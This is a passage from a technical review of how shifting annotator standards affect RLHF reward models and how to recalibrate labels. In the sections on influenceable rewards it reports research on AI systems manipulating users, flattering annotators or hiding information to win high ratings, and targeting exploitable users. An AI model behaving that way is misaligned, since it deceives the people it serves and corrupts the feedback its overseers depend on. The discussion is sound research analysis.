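They also trained a small reward model for each participant, using the Bradley-Terry formula. To see whose choices were hardest to predict, they split participants at the median on two measures, the consistency of their repeated answers and the agreement between their session models. Error rates averaged 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the lower half on both measures, the least stable group, than for the 147 people in the upper half on both.

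The next test was whether a reward model trained on one session became less accurate in later ones. In the least stable group, the error rate of models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions grew significantly with the number of questions since training. For the second session, the rise was not quite significant (p = 0.06). A regression in the paper implies that the error of first-session models in this group rose by only about 3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of questions, compared with about 1 point in the most stable group. By the same regression, the least stable group's error was about 10 points higher than the most stable group's at the start.

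Part of the gap between the groups follows from how the researchers formed them. If a person's session models disagree, a model trained on one session will predict the others badly. The growth over time is more informative, but it doesn't reveal the cause. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the least stable participants may have changed how much each fact mattered to them or answered more randomly, but their choices alone aren't enough to tell which. The participants were also laypeople deciding hypothetical cases over eight days, and months of paid annotation could change people more.

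The decline in personal models also does not carry over directly to a reward model trained on many annotators, because if some annotators come to care more about warmth and others less, their changes partly cancel. Keswani and colleagues also fine-tuned a single GPT-2 model on everyone's pooled answers. It made more errors than the personal models in every group, but the gap between the most and least stable participants shrank to 5 points. They did not test whether the pooled model went out of date.

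### What conflicting labels do to the scores

A developer who adds new labels to old ones trains on a mixture of standards. The reward model's scores, which the policy trains on, can then degrade without a matching drop in accuracy. Wu measured how much conflict among the labels a reward model can tolerate.

On some trials, the page showed the crowd workers the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. If annotators don't notice wrong labels, those labels can reach the reward model. Wu therefore trained reward models on 160,800 HH-RLHF comparisons after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. The models were DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with two billion. The 8,552 test comparisons kept their original labels.

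The strength of the reward signal was measured by the average margin, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The smaller model's margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%. Accuracy fell much less. For the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. It reached chance only at 50%, where the labels contain no information about which response is better.

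The Bradley-Terry formula explains why. If annotators prefer one response with probability 0.88, its score should be 2 points higher than the other's. Swapping 20% of labels at random lowers the observed preference to 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12, or about 0.73, which reduces the lead to about 1. The better response still scores higher, so the prediction stays correct. With unlimited data, random swaps would not reverse an ordering until they reached half the labels.

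If the swaps had only halved every score, halving the penalty coefficient would restore the original policy, because the optimal policy depends on the score divided by the coefficient. But the swaps also changed the order of some responses. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller reward model ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because these changes corrected errors almost as often as they introduced them.

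The correlation between the scores and response length also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels swapped. Training a policy on these scores would push it more toward long answers, whether or not any annotator wanted them.

To see how this affects an AI system's output, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select the best response to each prompt. Wu then graded the selected responses with the reward model trained on clean labels. Selecting with the clean model improved the average grade by 0.335, and this gain shrank as the share of swapped labels grew. With 50% of labels swapped, the selections were no better than random. But each reward model's own score for its selections kept rising as the number of responses to choose from grew, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen steady progress even when there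 was none.

No people graded these picks, and the experiment selected among existing responses without training a policy. Random swaps also resemble carelessness more than a shift in standards, which reverses similar pairs together. In a second version that comes closer to such a shift, Wu again swapped 30% of the labels, but chose either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Swapping the large-margin pairs left the reward signal mostly intact, while swapping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed it in both models.

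Because a change in weighting reverses the preferences in close pairs first, mixing labels from before and after the change may do more harm than the same number of random errors. The exact thresholds are unlikely to transfer to commercial reward models, which are typically much larger. The two-billion-parameter model tolerated twice as many swaps as the smaller one, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

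### How much of the policy's gain remains

A simple model with strong assumptions illustrates how a change in weighting could affect the policy. Its percentages are not measurements.

Suppose annotators' scores are a weighted sum of features such as accuracy and warmth, with weights w_e in the early period and w_l in the late one. Suppose also that the features are normally distributed across the starting model's responses, with a covariance matrix S that describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The penalty coefficient, written β in the opening section, is written b here.

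With normally distributed features, the optimal policy's weighting of responses by e^(r/b) moves the averages by S w_e / b and leaves the spread unchanged. Late annotators value the move at

gain under the late standard = w_l′ S w_e / b

where the prime turns a column of weights into a row, so that the product is a single number.

The natural comparison is the largest gain that any policy could achieve under the late standard while staying equally close to the starting model. Closeness here means the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the quantity that the penalty limits. The KL divergence of the policy trained on early weights is w_e′ S w_e / (2b²), and the largest late gain at that distance is √(w_l′ S w_l × w_e′ S w_e) / b. Dividing the actual gain by the largest possible one gives

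share kept = w_l′ S w_e / √(w_l′ S w_l × w_e′ S w_e)

The penalty coefficient cancels out. If the features are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, the share is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights.

In the running example, accuracy has a weight of 1 and the weight of warmth rises from 0.25 to 0.75. The numerator is 1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.25, or 1.19, and the denominator is 1.29, so the policy keeps 92% of the best available gain. If the weights changed far more, to 0.2 for accuracy and 1 for warmth, the policy would keep only 43%.

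The usual comparison with the starting model can hide these losses, because annotators may still prefer the policy even when the early labels have become a poor guide. With b = 1, early annotators would prefer the policy's response to the starting model's about 68% of the time. After the milder change, the figure rises to 69% because training made the policy slightly warmer and warmth now counts for more. A policy trained on the late weights would win 70% of the time. After the larger change, the old policy would win 58% of the time and a policy trained on the late weights 68%.

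The gain turns negative when w_l′ S w_e does. This can happen when annotators reverse their view of a quality. Suppose they first gave accuracy a weight of 0.5 and length a weight of 1, then grew impatient and changed the weight of length to −1. With uncorrelated features, w_l′ S w_e is 0.25 − 1, or −0.75, and the annotators would now prefer the starting model.

Gains can also be lost without such a reversal. If accurate responses tend to be colder, training for accuracy removes warmth. The table shows how the share of gains kept depends on the correlation between accuracy and warmth among the starting model's responses. The early weights are 1 for accuracy and 0.25 for warmth throughout.

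| Late weights | Correlation −0.5 | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 1, warmth 0.75 | 85% | 92% | 97% |
| Accuracy 0.2, warmth 1 | −9% | 43% | 76% |

In the lower left cell, the policy is slightly worse than its starting model by the late standard, although annotators valued both accuracy and warmth in both periods. The opening section's example, with the accurate but curt response A and the warmer response B, is even more extreme. With only those two responses to choose from, the policy can gain accuracy only by giving up warmth, so even the milder change in weights changes which response the optimal policy picks.

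Under the same assumptions, the share kept also follows from how often the better response changes. If the shift reverses the order of a share f of random pairs from the starting model, then

share kept = cos(180° × f)

The milder change reverses 13% of pairs and the larger one 36%. The loss is small at first and then grows quickly. The policy keeps 95% of the best gain when 10% of pairs reverse, 81% at 20%, 59% at 30% and none at 50%. The share of reversed pairs, f, again excludes ordinary inconsistency, so using the raw share of changed labels would overstate the loss.

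A real policy could do worse. Training can push it towards responses that the starting model rarely produced. The reward model had few labels for these responses and may score them wrongly under either standard. Annotators may also begin to care about a quality that they ignored before, in which case the early labels did nothing to preserve it.

If annotators' severity changes by the same amount for every response, later annotators would still prefer the policy to its starting model as often as earlier ones did, but they may reject more of its responses. If the threshold for an acceptable response rises by as much as training raised the average score, annotators will accept the policy's responses only as often as they once accepted the starting model's.

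Voters on Chatbot Arena behaved much like this, ranking fixed models in a stable order but rejecting more responses over time. Chen and colleagues conclude that whether a response is labeled acceptable depends on when it is judged. A comparable voter in 2024 would be more likely to reject a response that a voter accepted in 2023, so a fixed threshold may be too low a target for training a policy. The researchers inferred this from votes and did not train a reward model to test it.

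### What later judges have said about a trained policy

The InstructGPT study comes closest to a real test of whether such gains survive. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers from the same vendors, who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test. They ranked the models much as the training labellers did, and also strongly preferred every InstructGPT model to GPT-3.

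The initial gain was large. The project's labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. The new labellers were also no less discriminating than the training labellers, agreeing with each other 77.3% of the time compared with 72.6%. So the gain did not depend on the particular people who supplied the labels.

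The guide for the final evaluation also put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks, reversing the priorities used for the training labels. InstructGPT therefore kept its advantage over GPT-3 despite a deliberate change in priorities.

Ouyang and colleagues do not report how annotators judged the same outputs under the original priorities, so it is unknown how much of the gain was lost when the priorities changed. The comparison was also an easy test. GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, and InstructGPT made up facts less often, so InstructGPT did better on both helpfulness and truthfulness. Under the new guide, annotators could also still prefer a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low. A small improvement over an already capable model might not have survived if it was in a quality that counted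 for less under the new standard.

There appears to be no published study in which later annotators, known to hold a different standard, judge a policy trained on early labels. Son and colleagues have trained policies on drifting preferences, but they simulated the drift.

Such a test would be feasible. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes putting newly trained policies on Chatbot Arena alongside existing Llama models, with names hidden until after the vote. Visitors cast 12,190 votes in six days, an average of 190 for each pair of models. Votes from such a short period can't show a change in standards, but the same procedure could compare policies trained on labels from different periods.

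The developer would train one policy on early labels and another on the same number of late labels, keeping both equally far from the starting model. Annotators working to the late standard would then compare each policy with the starting model on the same prompts. The early policy's win rate would show whether its gains had survived, and the gap between its win rate and the late policy's would show how much improvement was lost by using outdated labels. Other annotators would judge the same responses by the early guidelines, which would help distinguish a change of standard from a difference in quality between the two sets of labels.

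The number of judgements needed to tell the early and late policies apart depends heavily on the size of the shift in standards. In the illustration, after the larger change in weights, the early policy has a win rate of 58% and the late one 68%. About 350 independent judgements of each policy would usually be enough to detect that gap. After the milder change, the win rates are 69% and 70%, and detecting the difference would take about 16,000 judgements of each.

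## Deciding which standard the reward model should follow

Correcting for a shift in annotators' standards requires choosing a standard to correct toward. A developer who adjusts new labels to agree with old ones preserves the early standard, and one who gives recent labels more weight adopts the late one. Making no correction also sets a standard, because training on all the labels together produces a blend of the early and late standards that nobody deliberately chose.

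### What pooling does

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analysed how a reward model blends judgements that depend on "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the model. They give the date of labelling as one example. They proved that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by the average probability that annotators prefer it to the other responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates the result for responses to a single prompt. The ranking can therefore depend on which other responses the developer sampled.

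When a reward model is trained on labels from both periods, the weight it gives to warmth also depends on the labelling schedule, which determines how many labels come from each period. In the running example, annotators preferred the accurate response A to the warmer response B with probability 0.62 before the shift and 0.38 after it. If 60% of the labels are early, A wins 52% of all comparisons and gets the higher score. If 60% are late, A wins 48% and B gets the higher score.

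A reward model trained on pooled labels can prefer a response that would rank lower if the two standards were averaged. Suppose one response explains a hazardous procedure in full and another leaves out the most dangerous step. Under an early guideline, the full answer scores 1 point higher. Under a later one, it scores 5 points lower. If 70% of the labels are early, the full answer wins 51% of the comparisons, so the reward model prefers it. Averaging the scores in the same proportions would put the safer answer ahead by 0.8 points.

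Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always recover the average ranking from comparisons if the context is hidden. But pooling gives the same ranking as averaging when the context adds the same kind of random noise to every response. A change in weighting doesn't meet this condition, because it affects some responses more than others.

### Five candidate standards

The initial standard keeps results comparable over time and protects the reward model from anything that later makes judgements worse, such as fatigue. This standard fails when the early annotators were mistaken or the world has changed. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems change what words such as "honesty" mean in practice. For example, once millions of people write with AI, whether a person or a machine wrote a text becomes an ethical question that earlier annotators had little reason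 to consider.

One reason to follow the current standard is that the policy serves today's users, and recent annotators may know more about its faults. But annotators' standards may also have changed because they are tired. And if the policy has accustomed them to flattery, adopting their new standard rewards the policy for having influenced them.

A written guideline lets the developer check labels from both periods against the same standard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a philosophical case for this kind of target. Where a person's preferences change or conflict, it proposes aligning AI systems with criteria for their task and role, such as what makes a good assistant. Annotators already make similar judgements when they assess how well a response follows instructions. However, no guideline covers everything, and annotators may come to interpret the same words differently.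 *The Specification Trap* argues that new labels don't necessarily solve this problem, because people may still use the old concepts to express them.

Averaging is most attractive when there is no stronger reason to follow one period's standard than the other's, or when the differences are mostly errors that cancel out. It works badly when the standards are incompatible, since the average of an old safety rule and its replacement is a rule that nobody approved. Averaging also requires someone to decide how much weight each period gets. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises the same difficulty for an individual, since there is no obvious way to weight a person's past, present and future selves.

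The last candidate is the standard people would hold after reflection, with full information and enough time. It would keep what annotators have learned and discard the effects of tiredness. However, some changes in values, such as those that come with a new way of life, leave people no better or worse informed, so reflection may not favour either the old values or the new ones. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) adds that requirements such as full information and freedom from pressure are themselves preferences about which preferences should count. Nobody can observe the ideal standard, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, doubt that anyone could reach the state of mind it requires. They cite a philosopher whose ideal observer would have to be omniscient.

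### When the AI influences the standard

Carroll and colleagues compare targets like these mathematically. They study a person who uses an AI system over time, but annotators are similar because each round of responses may change what they expect from the next.

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, in which actions change the state of the world and a fixed reward function evaluates the results. The paper's dynamic reward version adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes everything in the person that affects their evaluations. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition rule

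T(s_(t+1), θ_(t+1) | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

gives the probability of the next state of the world, s, and the next cognitive state, after action a. An action can therefore change how the person evaluates later actions. If no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and someone must choose whose evaluation counts.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values doing nothing at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. After seeing them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values doing nothing at −100 and seeing conspiracy theories at 100. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 points, while showing conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises the total, scoring each step by Bob's values at that time, will convert him even though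 he objected at the start.

The paper compares eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores their earlier objections to being influenced |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Entrenches views they might have outgrown |
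| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on improvements the AI could help bring about |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no AI influence on how they change | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Misses delayed harm, as with clickbait |
| Privileged reward | A version of the person that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to know which version that is |
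| ParetoUD | Every version, none of which may prefer inaction | May permit only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF resembles myopic reward in some respects, and that it resembles final reward because annotators judge a response after reading it. A response can therefore get a high rating by flattering annotators or hiding information from them. Training a reward model once and optimising it for a long time is closer to initial reward.

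A fixed target can still give an AI system a reason to influence people, as the paper shows with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants to be a poet but will hate the life once he has it. An AI system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Retraining the reward model may not help either. If the system has already converted Bob to conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them and endorse the influence in his new labels.

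The mathematics can't determine which objective is right. In another example, Diana is tired and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but she is glad of the nudges once she has exercised. Her example has the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, but a formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

These toy examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that such failures are common. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) is closer to practice because it trains language models on feedback from simulated users. Its results suggest that a model can learn to manipulate even if very few users give feedback it can exploit, and that it can learn to target those users. This is evidence that training can reward manipulation, but the paper doesn't measure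 lasting changes in anyone's standards.

Later work has also extended the theory. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that an AI system may have an incentive to make a group's preferences more alike, since uniform preferences might be easier to satisfy. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a population whose norms change, rather than a single user.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. They regard influence as unavoidable and propose limits on it. One limit, "reflective endorsement", requires that people are not too dissatisfied with what happened, judging by their final preferences. On its own, this limit has the same weakness as final reward, because a converted Bob would endorse his conversion. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with other limits, and present the combination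 as a starting point.

ParetoUD may be more practical for a reward model than for an AI assistant, because the developer can compare each new policy with the current one instead of with inaction. The developer would release an update only if it was at least as good under both the early and late standards. This would rule out an update that made responses warmer but less accurate if that change was worse under either standard, but allow one that made responses warmer and kept them just as accurate. The rule fails when a new safety guideline prohibits something the current policy does, because the fix could be worse under the early standard and therefore not be released.

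### Legitimate and arbitrary change

Whether a later standard should replace an earlier one depends largely on what caused the change. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Keswani and colleagues make a similar distinction for preference data, between changes that come from learning or reflection and arbitrary ones that come from fatigue or wandering attention. A developer should follow the first kind and ignore the second. New user needs are also a legitimate reason to change an annotation standard.

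Choices alone often don't show why an annotator started choosing differently. In the kidney-allocation study, some participants relied on fewer facts in later sessions, which could mean that they were tired or that they had worked out what mattered to them. Both explanations predict the same choices, so collecting more choices wouldn't show which one is correct.

Asking annotators for their reasons can help decide which standard to follow. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to judge whether one statement followed from another in 500 items, and to give a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the annotators reviewed all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They upheld 89% of their own. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 when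 the researchers kept only the labels that the original annotator upheld, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that a majority of the other annotators upheld.

Some of this rise is unsurprising, because removing rejected labels tends to remove disagreements. Annotators also saw each other's reasons, which may have persuaded them. But the procedure separated labels that people considered mistakes from differences they were willing to defend.

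A developer could use the same procedure on labels from two periods. Annotators would review their early and late labels in mixed order, when rested:

- If they reject the early label because they had missed a fact, they have learned something.
- If they reject the late label, it was probably careless.
- If they defend both, their priorities may have changed, and the developer has to choose between the standards on other grounds.

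It is best for annotators to record their reasons as they label. The crowd workers in Wu's experiment rarely noticed when the page showed their choice reversed, so annotators who explain a choice later may justify one they never made. An adjudicator with access to the sources can then check any factual claims in those reasons. Repeating judgements at the start and end of a working day can show whether a preference appears only when annotators are tired.

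### Three cases

In the first case, annotators learn to spot false citations. Inexperienced judges may reward citations just for being there. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users of a public site for comparing AI systems that search the web favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones (regression coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). But *SciArena* (2025) found that users of a platform for questions about scientific literature preferred correctly attributed citations, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges penalised responses whose citations didn't match their reference lists. These studies involved different people and different questions, so the contrast isn't evidence of learning. But if one team stopped rewarding irrelevant citations and began to prefer correct ones because it had started checking sources, the developer should follow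 the change.

In the second case, annotators get tired and start to favour short answers. If they prefer longer answers again after a rest, the developer should ignore the change. If they still prefer short answers and can point to padding in the long ones, they may have learned something.

In the third case, a company revises its safety guideline. The resulting change in the labels is deliberate, so the developer should follow it even if some annotators preferred the old rule. The labels can't show whether the company had good reasons for the revision.

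| Standard | False citations | Fatigue | New safety guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Keeps rewarding them | Keeps the rested preference | Keeps the old rule |
| Current | Penalises them | Favours short answers | Adopts the new rule once annotators apply it |
| Written guideline | Penalises them if it requires accurate sources | Depends on what it requires about length | Adopts the new rule |
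| Average | Penalises them weakly | Leans towards short answers | Mixes the two rules |
| After reflection | Penalises them | Keeps the rested preference | Depends on the reasons for the revision |

The initial standard works well only when fatigue caused the change, and the current standard works in every other case, so a rule based only on dates gets at least one case wrong. The guideline in force is the most defensible default, because someone is responsible for it and annotators from either period can be wrong about it. If it doesn't cover something, such as how much warmth should count, the developer can use annotators' reasons to decide and then add the decision to the guideline.

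### Reporting two measures

A developer can train towards one standard and still report results under two, as Chen and colleagues advise for Chatbot Arena. Results under a fixed standard show whether the responses have improved, and results under the current standard show whether they are good enough now. For example, a policy has improved if its share of acceptable responses rises from 70% to 80% by the March standard, but it still falls short of what people now expect if only 65% of the new responses are acceptable by the September standard.

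The fixed measure is hard to maintain because annotators who have learned to spot false citations can't easily judge as if they hadn't, even when they apply an archived guideline. A saved reward model trained on the early labels would keep the scoring fixed, but it may score unfamiliar responses badly.

The two measures should not always carry equal weight. For example, if a policy scores higher on the fixed measure because it gives detailed answers that the new safety guideline prohibits, the higher score is not a reason to release it.

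## Recalibrating with the labels already held

Once a developer has chosen a standard for the reward model, the cheapest way to apply it is to adjust the labels from other periods. Rescaling ratings can undo a change in severity, but not a change in weighting or meaning, because those changes alter which response counts as better. For changes in weighting or meaning, the developer can make labels made under the chosen standard count for more in training.

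### The limit of rescaling

Rescaling means passing every score through a strictly increasing function g, such as adding 1 or doubling. A higher score always produces a higher output, so the ranking stays the same. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) proves that s_i > s_j exactly when g(s_i) > g(s_j).

In the running example, the accurate response A has an early score of 2 and the warmer response B has 1.5. Annotators prefer B once they give warmth more weight, but no increasing function of these scores can rank B above A. Rescaling fails in the same way when annotators begin to count A's missing caveat as an inaccuracy.

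If the developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several responses, rescaling its scores has no effect. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that for this purpose a reward model only needs to rank the responses correctly. Rescaling does affect policy training, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient.

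Nonlinear functions need more care. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) uses a log-sigmoid function so that improving an already good response adds less reward. But adding 10 to every Bradley-Terry score for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, while it changes what the log-sigmoid does to the gaps between scores. The function shrinks the gap between 1.5 and 2 from 0.5 to 0.07, but shrinks the same gap between 11.5 and 12 to almost nothing. The paper therefore subtracts a reference score for the prompt from each score before transforming it.

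Rankings stay fixed only when the same function rescales every score. If the developer rescales only the late ratings, a late response can overtake an early one, which is why rescaling is useful for ratings pooled from two periods.

### Linking ratings through an anchor set

Suppose annotators rate an anchor set from 1 to 5 in both periods. The early ratings average 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.9, and the late ones average 3.3 with a standard deviation of 1.0. The responses are the same, so the developer can look for a straight line that converts late ratings to the early scale:

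linked rating = A × late rating + B

A = SD_early / SD_late

B = mean_early − A × mean_late

These values give the linked anchor ratings the same average and spread as the early ones. Here A is 0.9 / 1.0 = 0.9, and B is 3.8 − 0.9 × 3.3 = 0.83. A new response with a late rating of 4.0 gets a linked rating of 0.9 × 4.0 + 0.83 = 4.43.

If an older response to the same prompt had an early rating of 4.2, it would rank above the new response on raw ratings but below it on linked ratings, so preference pairs built from the two sets of ratings would have opposite labels. To adopt the late standard instead, a developer reverses the conversion, which turns an early 4.0 into (4.0 − 0.83) / 0.9 = 3.52.

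The developer can also use the anchor set to correct the threshold for acceptable responses. If late annotators accept 60% of the anchor responses, the developer can set the threshold at the reward score that 60% of those responses exceed. This does not change the reward model's ranking.

A and B are estimates, and their errors affect every linked rating. Suppose 100 anchor responses are each rated once per period, and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.6. The linking error is then about 0.08 points for a late rating near the average and about 0.13 for a late rating of 4.8. Rating more new responses doesn't reduce this error, because it shifts all their linked ratings in the same direction.

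*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026), which concerns banks of test questions, draws many plausible sets of values for the questions, calculates A and B separately for each set, and applies them to every value in that set. The spread of the final values then includes the uncertainty of the link.

The formula for A also assumes that a wider spread means annotators are using the scale differently. If late annotators are just less consistent, their random errors widen the spread, and A shrinks real differences between responses. Averaging several annotators' ratings of each anchor response reduces the problem. A straight line can also fail at the ends of the scale. In the example, a late 5 becomes 5.33, which no early annotator could have given.

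### When the anchors themselves have changed

The rating an anchor response deserves may change even though its text does not. For example, a response that names a country's current leader can become wrong after an election. Suppose 20 of 100 anchor responses have gone out of date and their ratings fall by 1.7 points, while the other 80 fall by 0.2 because annotators have become stricter. The average falls by 0.5, so a link based on averages would add 0.5 to every late rating, when only 0.2 is needed to correct for the stricter standard.

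Educational testing has the same problem with questions that change in difficulty. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods for finding such questions, explains that a badly chosen anchor can hide changes in some questions and make others falsely appear to have changed. One remedy is to start with a provisional anchor set, remove the questions that seem to have changed, and repeat the analysis until the set stops changing. Other procedures build up the set one question at a time. A short set is less likely to include a bad anchor but makes the link less precise.

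Another remedy is to reduce the influence of outliers. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration* filters its anchors and then fits the link with a loss close to absolute error, which gives outlying anchors less influence than squared error would. In the example, even the median change would give the right answer of 0.2.

These remedies work if most of the anchors are still good. If 80 of the 100 responses were out of date, a procedure that removes outliers would remove the 20 good ones. *Differential Item Functioning* also covers approximate methods, which don't require any particular question to have stayed exactly the same. These methods still can't check facts, so someone should review the anchor responses for outdated claims before looking at the new ratings.

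Uneven changes may also mean that annotators have changed more than their severity. After linking, the developer can compare each response's linked late rating with its early one. If warm responses tend to rise and cold ones tend to fall, annotators probably give warmth more weight than before. Removing those responses as bad anchors would hide this shift, and a link based on the remaining responses would treat a change in weighting as a change in severity.

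### A correction for each annotator

A single line for each period assumes that all its annotators use the scale in the same way. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, instead fits a line for each annotator j:

rating = slope_j × reward score + offset_j + error

The offset reflects the annotator's severity, and the slope reflects how widely the annotator spreads ratings. Lines fitted to a few ratings are unreliable, so PEBS pulls each annotator's values towards the average for all annotators:

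corrected value = w × annotator's own value + (1 − w) × average value

w = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values between annotators, and V is the sampling variance of this annotator's estimate. Suppose offsets vary between annotators with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each annotator's ratings scatter around their line with a standard deviation of 23 points. With six ratings, V for the offset is about 23² / 6 = 88, so w is 100 / 188, or 0.53. An annotator who seems 20 points harsher than average gets a correction of about 11 points. With 50 ratings, w is 0.90 and the correction is 18 points.

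The main test used PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. For 1,394 participants, Raj compared predicted ratings with ratings held out from fitting. The typical error was 25.52 points with one line for everyone, 23.73 with an uncorrected line for each person, and 23.33 with PEBS. PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with one line for everyone, and by 9.66% on PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings.

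Most of the improvement came from correcting severity. On PRISM, adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for adjusting only the slopes. The benefit from the offsets remained even when Raj shuffled the reward scores, because an annotator's average rating reflects harshness regardless of which responses were good.

The method improved predictions for about 72% of participants and worsened them for 28%. It pulls annotators with few ratings furthest toward the group, so it can erase a standard that is unusual but real. It also needs at least five ratings per person; with about three, it did worse than fitting a single line to everyone.

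Raj proves that this correction can't change which of two responses an annotator is predicted to prefer, as long as the slope is positive. Accordingly, accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without it. The size of the gaps still mattered when training a policy. In one test, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the policy reached a KL divergence of 1 from its starting model, while the corrected reward did not.

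The proof covers rescaled scores but not a model trained on new labels. Raj used corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new policies on them. Accuracy on held-out people rose by 12.9 points for Mistral-7B and 8.8 points for Llama-3-8B, though the Llama figure comes from a single run.

PEBS fits one line per annotator for the whole dataset, so it doesn't correct for annotators who change. To check whether the lines last, Raj fitted them to the earliest 80% of ratings and predicted the latest 20%. The error was still 7.55% lower than with one line for everyone. But PRISM came from a single collection effort, so the result may not hold for annotators who work for many months.

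A developer could correct a shift by fitting a separate line for each annotator in each period, relating their ratings to the reward model's scores. This would not require an anchor set, because the reward score stands in for the quality of each response. However, the reward model's mistakes would affect the correction. If it underrates a new style of response that the later policy produces, annotators who rate those responses fairly will look lenient. Converting ratings to a common scale also requires subtracting the offset and dividing by the slope, which greatly exaggerates small differences when the slope is close to zero.

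The benefit also depends on the reward model. In a test that grouped coherence ratings by prompt rather than annotator, the correction reduced the error by 42% with Phi-3-medium as the base model but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B. A developer should check the corrected ratings against held-out ones before using them.

### Replacing ratings with estimates of quality

Another way to correct for severity is to replace each raw rating with the Rasch model's estimate of the response's quality. If two responses both get a 5, but one was rated by an annotator whose severity is 1 log-odds unit higher, that response's quality estimate is about 1 unit higher.

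Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used this correction to compare the 19 sources of the summaries that OpenAI's annotators had rated. Their version of the model has separate thresholds for each annotator, so it also accounts for people who avoid the ends of the scale. T5 had the highest average raw rating of the AI models, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries.

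The ranking changed partly because a strict annotator who mostly used the middle of the scale had rated some of the winning model's summaries. But the new ranking is less certain than it looks, because it compares sources across 19 scales that may not be comparable. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who describe the study as a proof of concept, fitted the Rasch model separately to each source because the data could not support one model with an extra term for the source.

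A developer who fitted the Rasch model separately to early and late ratings would face the same problem. Fitting both periods together, with one quality value for each anchor response, puts all the estimates on one scale. The developer can then use the estimates as training targets for a reward model that learns from ratings, or to build preference pairs. The estimates correct only for changes that the Rasch model describes, so if annotators have come to value warmth more, the estimates will mix the old and new standards.

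### Weighting labels by age

Preference labels have no ratings to rescale, but the developer can still change how much each label counts. NS-DPO, a method Son and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, gives older labels less weight.

The method starts from a Bradley-Terry model in which the score depends on the time of the judgement, t:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = sigmoid(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

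Estimating a separate score function for every date would require a large number of labels from each one. NS-DPO estimates only the function for the present, T, and discounts each label by its age:

loss = −Σ g^(T−t−1) × log sigmoid(r(chosen, T) − r(rejected, T))

The discount g is between 0 and 1. Labels from the latest step, T − 1, have a weight of 1. If g is 0.95, labels from 20 steps earlier have a weight of 0.95^20, or about 0.36. As g approaches 1, the formula approaches the ordinary loss.

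NS-DPO trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues. They rearranged the formula for the optimal policy so that the score appears on the left:

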